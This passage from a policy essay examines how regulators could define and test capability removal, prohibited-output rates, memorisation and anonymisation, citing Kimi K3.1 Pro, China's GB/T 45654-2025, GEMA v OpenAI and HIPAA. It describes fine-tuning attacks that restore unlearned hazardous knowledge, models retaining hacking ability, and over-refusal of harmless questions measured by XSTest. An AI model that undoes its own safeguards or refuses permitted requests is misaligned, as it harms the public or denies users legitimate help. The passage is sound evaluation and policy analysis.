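Further training can also repair general damage caused by unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on general questions was 26% after unlearning, close to guessing. A recovery attack raised its score on the dangerous subject by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy to 55%, so much of the apparent recovery came from repairing the model's general ability.

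Even with these findings, the removal methods that five examples undid still fail. Five examples on other subjects can't teach a model hundreds of facts about biology, though they might restore its ability to pick a letter. A fairer test is to train the model on some of the removed facts and question it on the others, as in the work behind the 88% figure. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several answer formats and giving each test an "injection budget", a cap on how much information it may put into the model. They concede that their ways of measuring that amount are rough. An inspector could also give the same further training to a model that never had the knowledge. If both models learn at the same speed, the tested model learned the facts from the training instead of recovering them.

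### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its earlier model, Kimi K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model's hacking ability rise during this training and traced the rise to security content in the general data and to security exercises. Moonshot removed both before the release. In the company's own test, the model receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program.

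*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so leaving out the material prevented about a sixth of the increase over Kimi K3. A rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

Even that sixth is uncertain. The four scores exactly match 19, 17, 7 and 18 successes out of 21, and the only task counts below 200 that fit all four are multiples of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the removal made a difference of two tasks. The 95% confidence interval for 17 successes out of 21 runs from about 58% to 95%, which includes the other version's score.

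No sensible duty to remove a capability could accept a model that succeeds at four tasks in five. But Moonshot didn't claim to have removed the capability. It said that openly available models should not extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and argued that defenders benefit from access too. In an independent test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found the released model about as good at attacking three simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June. The result supports Moonshot's claim about how its model compares with others, and shows how much capability remained.

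The case also suggests that some dangerous capabilities overlap too much with useful ones to be removed. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or to fix it. A developer can probably leave out knowledge of particular pathogens without ruining a model for biology students, but a model that can't hack at all may also be bad at programming.

### Four definitions of removal

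| Definition of removal | Quantity measured | Main source of error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below a fixed limit | Share of test tasks solved | Number of tasks | The score may not track danger |
| No better than a model that never saw the material | Difference between two models' scores | Number of tasks, and variation between training runs | The reference model may itself be dangerous |
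| No meaningful help to people | Difference in success with and without the model | Number of participants | Slow and costly, on substitute tasks |
| Minimum cost of recovery | Data or computation needed to restore the capability | Skill of the testers | A better attack lowers the cost |

**A fixed limit** is the easiest to check. With about 1,300 questions, as in WMDP-Bio, a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. However, the limit is hard to interpret without knowing the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a limit of 40% could reject a model that knows no biology. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and a regulator would have to do the same.

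**A reference model** solves that problem, because a model that was never trained on the material can exploit the same shortcuts. The sampling margin for the difference between two models is larger, about 3.3 points in the same example if the errors are independent. Training the reference can cost as much as training the original, and measuring how much scores vary from run to run would take several references. The rule must also list "the material", and a narrow list leaves the developer with almost no duty. If it covers only the security data that Moonshot removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro is more or less its own reference model and passes with a score of 81%.

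**A trial with people** comes closest to measuring the harm the duty is meant to prevent. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare their results. In 2024 OpenAI had 50 biology experts and 50 students answer questions about creating a biological threat, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work on harmless tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core steps, compared with 7% of those with only the internet.

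That result is compatible with AI giving no help or a good deal of it. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore can't count as compliance by itself, or developers would have a reason to run small trials. The rule would have to state how much help is too little to matter and require evidence that the true figure is below that, as drug regulators do for generic medicines. Delay is also a problem, because the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared.

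**A minimum cost of recovery** is the only one of the four that directly distinguishes a hidden capability from an absent one. Testers measure the cost of the best attack they tried, so the true minimum may be lower but not higher. They also can't easily verify a high minimum. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, which was heavier than in any comparable study the team found, took about 17 hours on two chips, probably about $100 of rented computing. To confirm that recovery costs at least a million dollars, testers would have to spend most of that amount or extrapolate.

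A rule could measure removal against the amount of training needed to teach the subject to a model that never saw it. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the unlearned model recovered the subject with 13 million tokens of training, while the strictly filtered model needed 92 million to learn it, so unlearning gave about 14% of the resistance that filtering did. A rule could require, say, 90%. This comparison also accounts for tests that teach the model the subject, since the same training would teach both models. The rule would also need a fixed limit on the initial score, because otherwise a model that still solves 81% of hacking tasks could meet the required percentage.

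### When the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, suspend users and withdraw the model if a test is found to have missed something. For such a company, monitoring a model that refuses dangerous requests may prevent nearly as much harm as removing its ability to fulfil them. A company that publishes the model's parameters, or weights, gives up these options, because anyone can download the model, fine-tune it and keep it. According to the US standards agency NIST, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop attacks, even before anyone had altered the model.

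A false pass is therefore permanent for an open model, and the evidence behind it weakens as computing gets cheaper and researchers find better attacks. A model that barely meets a minimum recovery cost on the day of release will probably fall below it later, so the minimum has to include a margin for attacks that nobody has tried yet. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their protections, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with relevant documents in the prompt.

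False fails also do harm, because open models let people keep their data on their own machines and let outside researchers study safety. Testing before release perhaps need not take long. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough for an exam and a fine-tuning attack, but not for a trial with several hundred people. Regulators who want such a trial could run it earlier on closed models. AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, a lag that gives some warning of what the next open release will be able to do.

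## Defining the exclusion of prohibited content from a model's output

A rule excluding prohibited content applies to what a system produces, so an inspector doesn't have to work out what the model has stored or what it could do after further training. The rule still has to specify which outputs count as failures, which requests the inspector may use, and whether the inspector examines the model's raw answers or what reaches users after filtering. The fullest existing attempt to write such a rule with numbers comes from China.

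### The Chinese standard

*Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and lists 31 kinds of unacceptable content. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as obscenity, defamation and breaches of privacy, while others are political, such as incitement to subvert state power. The calculations in its tests don't depend on what is on the list, so another country could use the tests without adopting the censorship.

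| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on the 31 kinds of content | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% clean |
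| Personal data in the training data | 4,000 items | No item without consent or another legal basis |

The standard's main text contains the 90% requirement, a ban on any data source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content, and a duty to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, though it sets no numerical threshold for that duty. The sample sizes and the other pass marks in the table come from an appendix of reference methods. The whole standard is formally voluntary, as the T in GB/T indicates, although its stated purposes include supporting the registration of AI services with the authorities. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry.

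The appendix doesn't specify who writes the questions. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), an earlier document from the committee responsible for the standard, let a provider do its own assessment, including of the question banks, or hire someone else to do it. The provider therefore probably writes its own test questions. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, but doesn't clearly require a different bank for the test.

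A permitted failure rate of 10% is less lax than it sounds, because it applies to the model's unfiltered answers to questions chosen to cover prohibited subjects, and such questions are a small part of ordinary traffic.

### How often the tests give the wrong verdict

A model that would give acceptable answers to 89% of the questions it might face, just short of the requirement, would still score at least 900 out of 1,000 about 17% of the time. A model with a true rate of 91%, which meets the requirement, would score below 900 about 12% of the time. A score of exactly 900 has a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 92%. The standard treats that score as a pass, even though the model's true rate could be above or below the requirement.

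The appendix also specifies an automated check of at least 1,000 answers, with the same pass mark. If the two samples were independent and the software gave the same verdicts as the human assessors, a model at 89% would pass both checks only about 3% of the time, and a model at 91% would fail at least one about 23% of the time. Retries make passing easier, and the test method doesn't limit them. Given five attempts at the manual check, each with new questions, the model at 89% would pass at least once about 60% of the time.

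These figures treat the questions as a sample from a very large set. If the bank holds only 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 covers half of it. If the model also handles a given question the same way every time, and the regulator cares only about the bank, the error rates for one manual check fall from 17% and 12% to about 9% and 5%. The result then describes only how the model handles those 2,000 questions.

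A more serious weakness is that one average covers all 31 kinds of content. Seven of them concern violations of other people's rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and unauthorised use of a person's likeness. The question bank needs only 20 questions on each of these seven, or 140 out of 2,000 in total. A model could fail all 140, answer everything else acceptably and still score about 93%. Obscenity shares a category with violence, and that category needs only 50 questions, or 2.5% of the bank. A rule meant to protect individuals from serious harm needs a separate limit for each kind of content that can cause it, and a sample large enough to check each limit.

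The training-data check is more precise. A dataset that was 95% clean would reach the 96% threshold only about twice in a thousand attempts. But the threshold is lenient, since it would allow 40 million unclean documents in a billion.

The personal-data check appears much stricter, since a single unlawful item in the sample means failure. Yet if one item in 10,000 is unlawful, the probability that 4,000 random items include none is

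$$0.9999^{4000} \approx 0.67,$$

so the data would pass about two times in three. A billion items would then contain about 100,000 unlawful ones. Even a developer whose data were ten times cleaner would fail about 4% of the time.

The appendix adds another sample, of at least 1,000 items or 10% of the data known to contain personal information. This sample can detect unlawful items far more reliably. If 1% of all items contain personal information, an overall rate of one unlawful item in 10,000 means that one in 100 items with personal information is unlawful, and a sample of 1,000 of these would almost certainly include some. But the developer has to know which items contain personal information, and it probably never sought consent for the ones it failed to recognise. Because the main text requires a legal basis for every item, a person whose data the samples missed should still have grounds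 for complaint after the developer passes the test.

### Why the refusal test has two sides

A model that refused every request would produce no prohibited content and could get a perfect score on the content test. The standard therefore also tests the model on questions it should answer. A model fails if it refuses everything, answers everything, or refuses at random.

This works only if the harmless questions resemble the harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama 2, released the same year, refused 38% of them outright. Questions about cooking would not have revealed these refusals. The Chinese question bank must include at least 20 questions on each of several sensitive subjects, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history, gender and health.

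With only 300 questions each, the refusal tests are less precise than the content test. A model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse will pass that test about 28% of the time, while a model that refuses 96% will fail it about 15% of the time. The same probabilities apply to models that wrongly refuse 6% and 4% of the harmless questions, respectively.

The test covers only the questions in the bank, so if a provider leaves out lawful questions that the government finds awkward, its model can refuse them all without lowering its score. Still, the standard treats excessive refusal as a failure. The European and American duties described below limit what a system may produce or a platform may host, but not how much harmless material a system may refuse.

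### Copyrighted text

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign the copyright chapter promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material, and promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use. The code sets no failure rate, no minimum length for a copied passage and no test.

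A court can find a breach without knowing how often a model fails. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Munich's regional court (LG München I) largely ruled in GEMA's favour in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (November 2025). GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as asking for the lyrics of a named song, and the answers recognisably reproduced them. Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

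OpenAI objected that the outputs weren't consistent and that GEMA had provoked them by trying its prompts several times. To show that users can steer a model into producing lyrics, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 parts, each meant to draw out one word. Together, the answers produced two lines from each of two songs. The court agreed that provocation is possible and that responsibility might then pass to the user. But it found that GEMA's short questions were nothing like the riddle, and it ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

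The distinction between simple and provoking prompts helps define a test population. It makes the developer responsible for what ordinary requests produce, but perhaps not for what an elaborate attack extracts. Many requests fall between these two, so a rule that relied on the distinction would need examples.

LG München I did not require the model to reproduce the lyrics at any minimum rate. The court held that the model contained a copy if the model could generate statistically likely text that recognisably reproduced the lyrics, and that the lyrics were made available to the public if they could be retrieved. It treated a 15-word extract as a protected work even though the same answer also contained made-up text.

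The court also refused OpenAI a six-month grace period, although it accepted that researchers have found no complete way to prevent such outputs. It refused because the company had known of the complaint for over a year and, by its own account, could train a new model in six months.

OpenAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the Munich court's order. The order covers copies in the model as well as in its output, so an output filter alone might not be enough to comply. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that developers may have to combine filters with licences or retraining.

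The law is not settled. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the case was still under appeal in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026). On 31 July 2026 the same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno. That decision also depended on relatively simple prompts (Morrison Foerster, *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*), and it was not final when the law firm CMS reported it. It contradicts a British ruling on whether a model contains copies, made in a case brought by the picture agency Getty (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

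### Measuring memorised text

For exact copies of text, an inspector can sometimes calculate the failure rate without collecting a sample of answers. Multiplying the probabilities that a language model assigns to a passage's tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it, gives the probability $q$ that the model will produce the whole passage:

$$q = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}).$$

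For a 50-token passage, $q$ is about 61% if each token has a probability of 99%, and about 0.5% if each has a probability of 90%.

A user can try more than once. The probability of getting at least one exact copy in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each attempt has a probability $q = 0.5\%$ of reproducing a passage, about 580 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one copy. Hayes and colleagues use this calculation in *Measuring Memorization through Probabilistic Discoverable Extraction* (2024), where they count a passage as extractable if the probability of getting it within a chosen number of attempts reaches a chosen level. An older method switches off the model's randomness and checks a single output for the passage, which can miss text that users would obtain after a few hundred tries.

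Cooper and colleagues applied the calculation to whole books in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the next 50. With Llama 3.1 70B, that probability exceeded 50% for about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book. The models had memorised far less of most books tested.

The calculation works even when $q$ is one in a billion. Establishing a rate that low by asking questions would take about three billion clean attempts. But the inspector needs access to the model's probabilities. LG München I notes that OpenAI's programming interface can supply some of them, calculated before the randomness settings take effect.

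The result also covers only one prompt and one exact wording. Altered lyrics can infringe copyright too, as the Munich judgment shows, so $q$ understates the probability of an infringing answer. $q$ also excludes the effect of filters, which may stop the passage before a user sees it.

A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, including lyrics it never saw, so a limit of zero for $q$ isn't workable. A rule could instead compare the model with one trained without the text, much as an erasure rule would use a retrained reference. It could also limit the expected number of copies, which depends on $q$ and on how often users ask for the passage.

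### Intimate images and child abuse material

Inspectors can't do such a calculation for sexual images, because there are too many possible prohibited images to list. Testers have to request images and count the failures, or regulators have to rely on something other than a failure rate.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, whether real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A regulator can check compliance case by case, but the duty begins only after somebody has published the image and the victim has found it.

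The authorities that responded to Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 mostly demanded that the company act. India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what action it had taken. California's attorney general demanded that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing the images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and restored access after the company offered further safeguards, while the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations. None of them appears to have published a failure rate or a test that Grok had to pass. An authority that blocks a service until it is safe enough needs a way to decide when it has met that standard, and xAI also had an interest in knowing when Grok had met it.

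Counting failures is hard because a picture doesn't show whether its subject consented. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok dealt with this by telling the chatbot that the subjects hadn't consented. A rule could instead count every sexualised image of an identifiable real person as a failure unless the provider had a record of consent. Testers could then classify the results consistently, but providers would probably block some lawful images, such as a swimwear company's edited photographs of its own models.

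A test that finds a model can produce child sexual abuse material may itself create an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test models for this ability. Testers without such permission may have to rely on indirect evidence. A model that can produce both sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children may be able to combine them, though this is weaker evidence than a direct test would provide.

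Inspectors can also check the training data, but a random sample is very unlikely to include material this rare. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that links to about 5.85 billion images. A random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.07% chance of including at least one of them. Thiel found many by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with lists of known abuse material. Software can run that comparison on every item, so a rule can require a full check for known images, though this check would miss new images that aren't on any list.

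### Who can accept a rate above zero

A copyright owner can accept copying in return for payment, and LG München I pointed out that OpenAI could take a licence. The parties can therefore negotiate a failure rate above zero for copyrighted text if the owner is willing. A person can consent to a particular intimate image, but that doesn't allow a regulator or developer to accept failures on behalf of everyone else, and nobody can consent to sexual images of a child.

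In China, a standards committee accepted the 10% rate. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China list the drafting organisations, which include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the police ministry. It makes sense to consult developers because they know what is technically achievable, but they also benefit from a lenient standard. None of the listed organisations appears to represent users, copyright owners or victims of image abuse.

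A legislature could set a maximum failure rate without declaring any abusive image acceptable if it kept the provider's duty to maintain safeguards separate from the victim's rights. Each image would remain unlawful, and the victim could demand its removal and claim compensation. The failure rate would determine only whether the provider's safeguards were good enough to keep offering the service or avoid a regulatory fine. German law already makes a similar distinction. A court can impose the kind of fine OpenAI faces only if the company was at fault, but the output is infringing either way.

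Victims might reasonably object that a provider has little reason to reduce its failure rate below the permitted limit. Having to compensate victims for every image would give the provider a reason, if victims could find the images and trace them to it.

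## How privacy law judges that data no longer identify anyone

Privacy law generally stops applying to data that no longer identify anyone. A US hospital that removes enough detail from its records can share them with researchers or sell them without asking its patients. Regulators have to decide how much risk of re-identification is acceptable. They can't observe that risk directly, because it depends on what strangers know and how hard they try to identify people. The same judgment matters for trained models, because the right to erasure doesn't cover a model that counts as anonymous.

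### Two routes in US health privacy law

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify patient records. The Department of Health and Human Services explains both in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*.

The route called safe harbor requires the holder to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The holder can keep the year of a birth or admission but not the day, must put everyone over 89 into a single group, and can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

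Anyone can check most of that list without statistics, but following it doesn't guarantee any particular level of risk. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%. That is still roughly 130,000 people. The estimate also covers only those three details, and a record that includes an occupation or a rare diagnosis may be easier to recognise.

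The other route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must conclude that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no number for "very small", because the risk from the same data depends on the setting. For example, attackers can use voter registers to put names to records, and HHS notes that the register was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin. An expert might judge the same kind of record riskier in North Carolina.

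The expert needs no particular degree or licence. If HHS's enforcement office investigates, it looks at the expert's training and experience. The expert must document the methods and results that justify the conclusion, and the data holder must give them to the office on request. The holder chooses the expert, and HHS says the process may take several rounds before the expert and the holder's data managers agree. The holder therefore has some influence over the conclusion, though HHS says that the usefulness of the data has no bearing on whether the risk counts as very small.

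HIPAA doesn't require an expert's determination to expire, but some experts set a time limit because computing power and public information change. When the limit passes, an expert should review future releases, such as the next month's records. Data already released don't automatically stop meeting the standard. Time limits work well for a monthly data feed, but if a new review finds a problem, no one can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded or a model whose weights are public.

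### Regulators that chose a number

The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada publish reports of the clinical trials that companies submit when they seek approval for a drug. Both recommend that the risk of identifying a participant be at most 0.09. The number means the chance that someone who knows a participant's details, such as age, sex and country, would pick the right record. If $k$ participants share those details, the chance is $1/k$, so the limit requires

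$$\frac{1}{k} \le 0.09, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \ge 11.1.$$

People usually describe the 0.09 limit as a minimum group size of 11, but $1/11$ is 0.0909, which is slightly over the limit, so a strict reading requires 12. The European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* gives the formula $1/0.09$ and describes reports on one drug, Alprolix, that withheld the median, minimum and maximum values for subgroups of 11 or fewer. A rule with penalties should state the group size as well as the fraction, or developers and inspectors may disagree about groups of exactly 11.

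The number is a convention and doesn't come from measuring how often attackers succeed. US Medicare's administrators also hide counts below 11. Companies have often avoided calculating a risk at all. Parexel, which runs clinical trials for drug makers, reports that only one of the 11 procedures the European Medicines Agency published in 2021 used a quantitative approach. The agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which covers submissions to both regulators, describes the required risk in words, as "low or very low".

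The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Implementation Notice 2020-03* (2020) sets no mandatory minimum group size, on the ground that no single minimum suits every release.

The European Commission set a much larger minimum group size in July 2026, when it adopted a decision requiring Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, each user must be in a group of at least 1,000, and 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

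| Rule | Minimum group | What the members share |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA safe harbor | More than 20,000 residents | First three digits of the ZIP code |
| Clinical reports in Europe and Canada | 11 or 12 participants | All the identifying details in the report that an attacker might know |
| Google search data | 1,000 users | Region, type of device and language |

These numbers aren't comparable, because the people counted in each have different things in common. Dividing 20,000 residents by sex and year of birth gives groups of about 110 people on average, and much smaller ones at the oldest ages. In Google's case, the words of a search can identify someone regardless of the size of the group. The Commission's decision therefore also requires deleting any search containing a word or name that fewer than 50 people used in the past year, and the longest 5% of searches in each language, according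 to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*.

A minimum group size also fails to protect people when everyone in the group has the same sensitive trait. If all 12 men of a certain age in a trial have HIV, an attacker who knows that a neighbour is one of them learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

### The European test

European privacy law sets no general numerical threshold for when data count as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) would replace guidance from 2014. The Board invited comments until 30 October 2026 and doesn't appear to have adopted a final text. SKW Schwarz, a law firm, notes that negotiations over the EU's data reform have also touched on the definition of personal data, so the law that the guidelines interpret may change too.

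Under the draft, data are anonymous if the likelihood of identifying a person is "insignificant" in reality, even if it isn't zero. That likelihood can differ from one holder to another. This approach follows *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The SRB, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can reverse the codes and anonymous for one that can't. The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

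The identification risk has to be insignificant for every person in the dataset. If one person remains identifiable and the holder doesn't separate that person's record from the rest, the whole dataset counts as personal data. Testing a random sample can't show that the risk is insignificant for everyone. By the rule of three, an inspector who can't identify any of 300 randomly chosen people still hasn't ruled out 10,000 identifiable people in a dataset of a million. The inspector would do better to test the people who look easiest to identify, or to ask for a mathematical bound on the risk that covers everyone.

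An attacker must also have enough confidence in the result to treat the person differently. In the EDPB's example, someone who tries to infer the salaries of all an organisation's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which, hasn't identified anyone. The same reasoning may explain why a risk of 0.09 can be acceptable even though few people would call 9% insignificant. Someone who guesses among 11 records has that chance of being right each time, but can't tell which guesses are correct.

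The EDPB lets a holder assess the risk of identification either by considering what each possible recipient could realistically do or by assuming that all recipients have the same information and tools. The realistic assessment can produce a false pass if the holder overlooks something a recipient can do. The simpler one produces more false fails because it treats some harmless data as personal.

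Data can also stop being anonymous if better techniques or newly available information make identification likely enough. The GDPR then applies again, and the holder becomes accountable for what it does with the data. The EDPB expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, and calls periodic reassessment good practice.

It is less clear whether contractual promises can reduce the risk. The EDPB's draft treats a contract that forbids identification as a supplement to technical protection, since the parties may change or ignore it. For Google's search data, the Commission relies on contracts and yearly audits to reduce the remaining risk to an insignificant level. In a letter to the Commission, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), accepted that contracts could do this because a binding decision imposed them, but warned that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere. Peter Craddock,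 a Brussels lawyer, considers the letter hard to reconcile with the board's draft, according to *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026).

Google and the Commission also disagreed about how to test whether people could be re-identified. Google said its staff had re-identified users in under two hours from data treated with the proposed method. The Commission's adviser, Damien Desfontaines, replied that Google had ignored the contracts and used more resources than a real recipient would, PPC Land reports. His team had tested attacks on a chosen person, a random record and large numbers of users, while Google had looked for the worst cases. The worst cases matter if the law protects every person, and some of Google's findings led the Commission to require larger groups. Google also has a commercial interest in keeping its data and has appealed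 against the decision (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

### Inferences with and without a person's records

A dataset can reveal something about people whose data it never contained. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank's old loan records show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank uses this pattern to predict that a new applicant will default. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't make the old records the applicant's personal data.

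The question is harder when the person's own record is in the dataset. Paragraph 71 of the draft recommends tracing how someone reached the inference. If that process is too opaque to trace, the holder can compare two versions of the data. Let $D$ be the original dataset, $D'$ the same dataset without anything about John Smith, and $A$ the anonymisation process. Someone tries to infer a fact about Smith from $A(D)$ and from $A(D')$. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from what the data show about people in general. If it works only with $A(D)$, it depends on Smith's records.

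If $A$ is the training of a model, $A(D')$ is the retrained reference used to define erasure. Both tests compare what people can learn with what they could have learned if Smith's records had never been there, and neither blames the developer for what a model infers about Smith from other people's data. A certificate for unlearning therefore also limits inferences. If an inference about Smith succeeds with probability $p$ from a retrained model, it succeeds from the unlearned one with probability at most

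$$e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta.$$

If $p$ is 20% and $\delta$ is negligible, the limit is about 22% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 54% for $\varepsilon = 1$. The EDPB doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable. Its footnotes refer to an inference that works "in the same way" and to a "significantly different" belief, so a rule-writer would still have to choose a number.

The comparison takes much more computation for models than for tables. A holder can recalculate a table without Smith in seconds, but a developer would have to retrain a large language model, probably several times. Anonymity also requires the result to hold for everyone in the data, not only for people who ask for erasure. Training with differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, but it lowers the model's quality somewhat.

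### When a model itself is anonymous

The EDPB applied the test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Earlier that year, Hamburg's privacy regulator had argued that large language models don't store personal data. The EDPB said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting training data about a person from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data, for instance by imitating someone's voice, is not anonymous.

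Authorities can consider how the developer selected and cleaned the data, how it trained the model and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference. They can also conclude that the model is not anonymous if the documentation doesn't show that the developer's measures worked. The Opinion doesn't set a pass mark for any of these assessments.

It also doesn't specify whether the likelihood applies to one query or to all the queries the model will ever receive. One disclosure per million queries might look insignificant to an individual user, but on a service as busy as ChatGPT, that rate would mean thousands of disclosures a day.

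A developer gains a lot if its model is found to be anonymous. People can't demand erasure from an anonymous model, and the EDPB accepts that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later use if that use involves no personal data, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully. If a model is wrongly found to be anonymous, everyone whose data was used to train it therefore loses a legal right. As with tests for erasure, an authority should first require evidence that the developer's tests can detect training data in a model known to contain it.

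### How well de-identification works

*Harder Than You Think* (Kwok and Lafky, 2011) describes an experiment on safe harbor commissioned by a US government health office. A team tried to match about 15,000 patient records de-identified under HIPAA with a commercial database of names and addresses, then checked its matches against the true identities. Most were wrong, and only two patients, or 0.013%, were correctly matched. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.05%, but it accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that an attacker with more skill or better data would have matched more patients.

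*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks, which re-identified 26% of records on average. Only two of the 14 targeted data de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those two, the experiment with 15,000 patients, involved health data. The high average therefore mainly reflects attacks on poorly protected data.

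Later studies found higher rates even under safe harbor. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2018), in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, took names from local news stories about accidents and illnesses and looked for matching stays in hospital data from Maine and Vermont. They found a unique match for 28.3% of the names in Maine and 34% in Vermont. When they altered the data to meet safe harbor, the shares fell to 3.2% and 10.6%. A unique match can be wrong, but the comparison suggests that safe harbor removed most of the risk in both states, though nearly a third of it remained in Vermont.

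Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues (2017) examined a study of chemicals in Californian homes in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*. They correctly named about a quarter of the participants in one neighbourhood from data that met HIPAA's safe harbor standard. Replacing the year of birth with a ten-year range cut the share to about 3%. The study was small, and its participants came from a known neighbourhood, which makes them much easier to find than patients in a national dataset.

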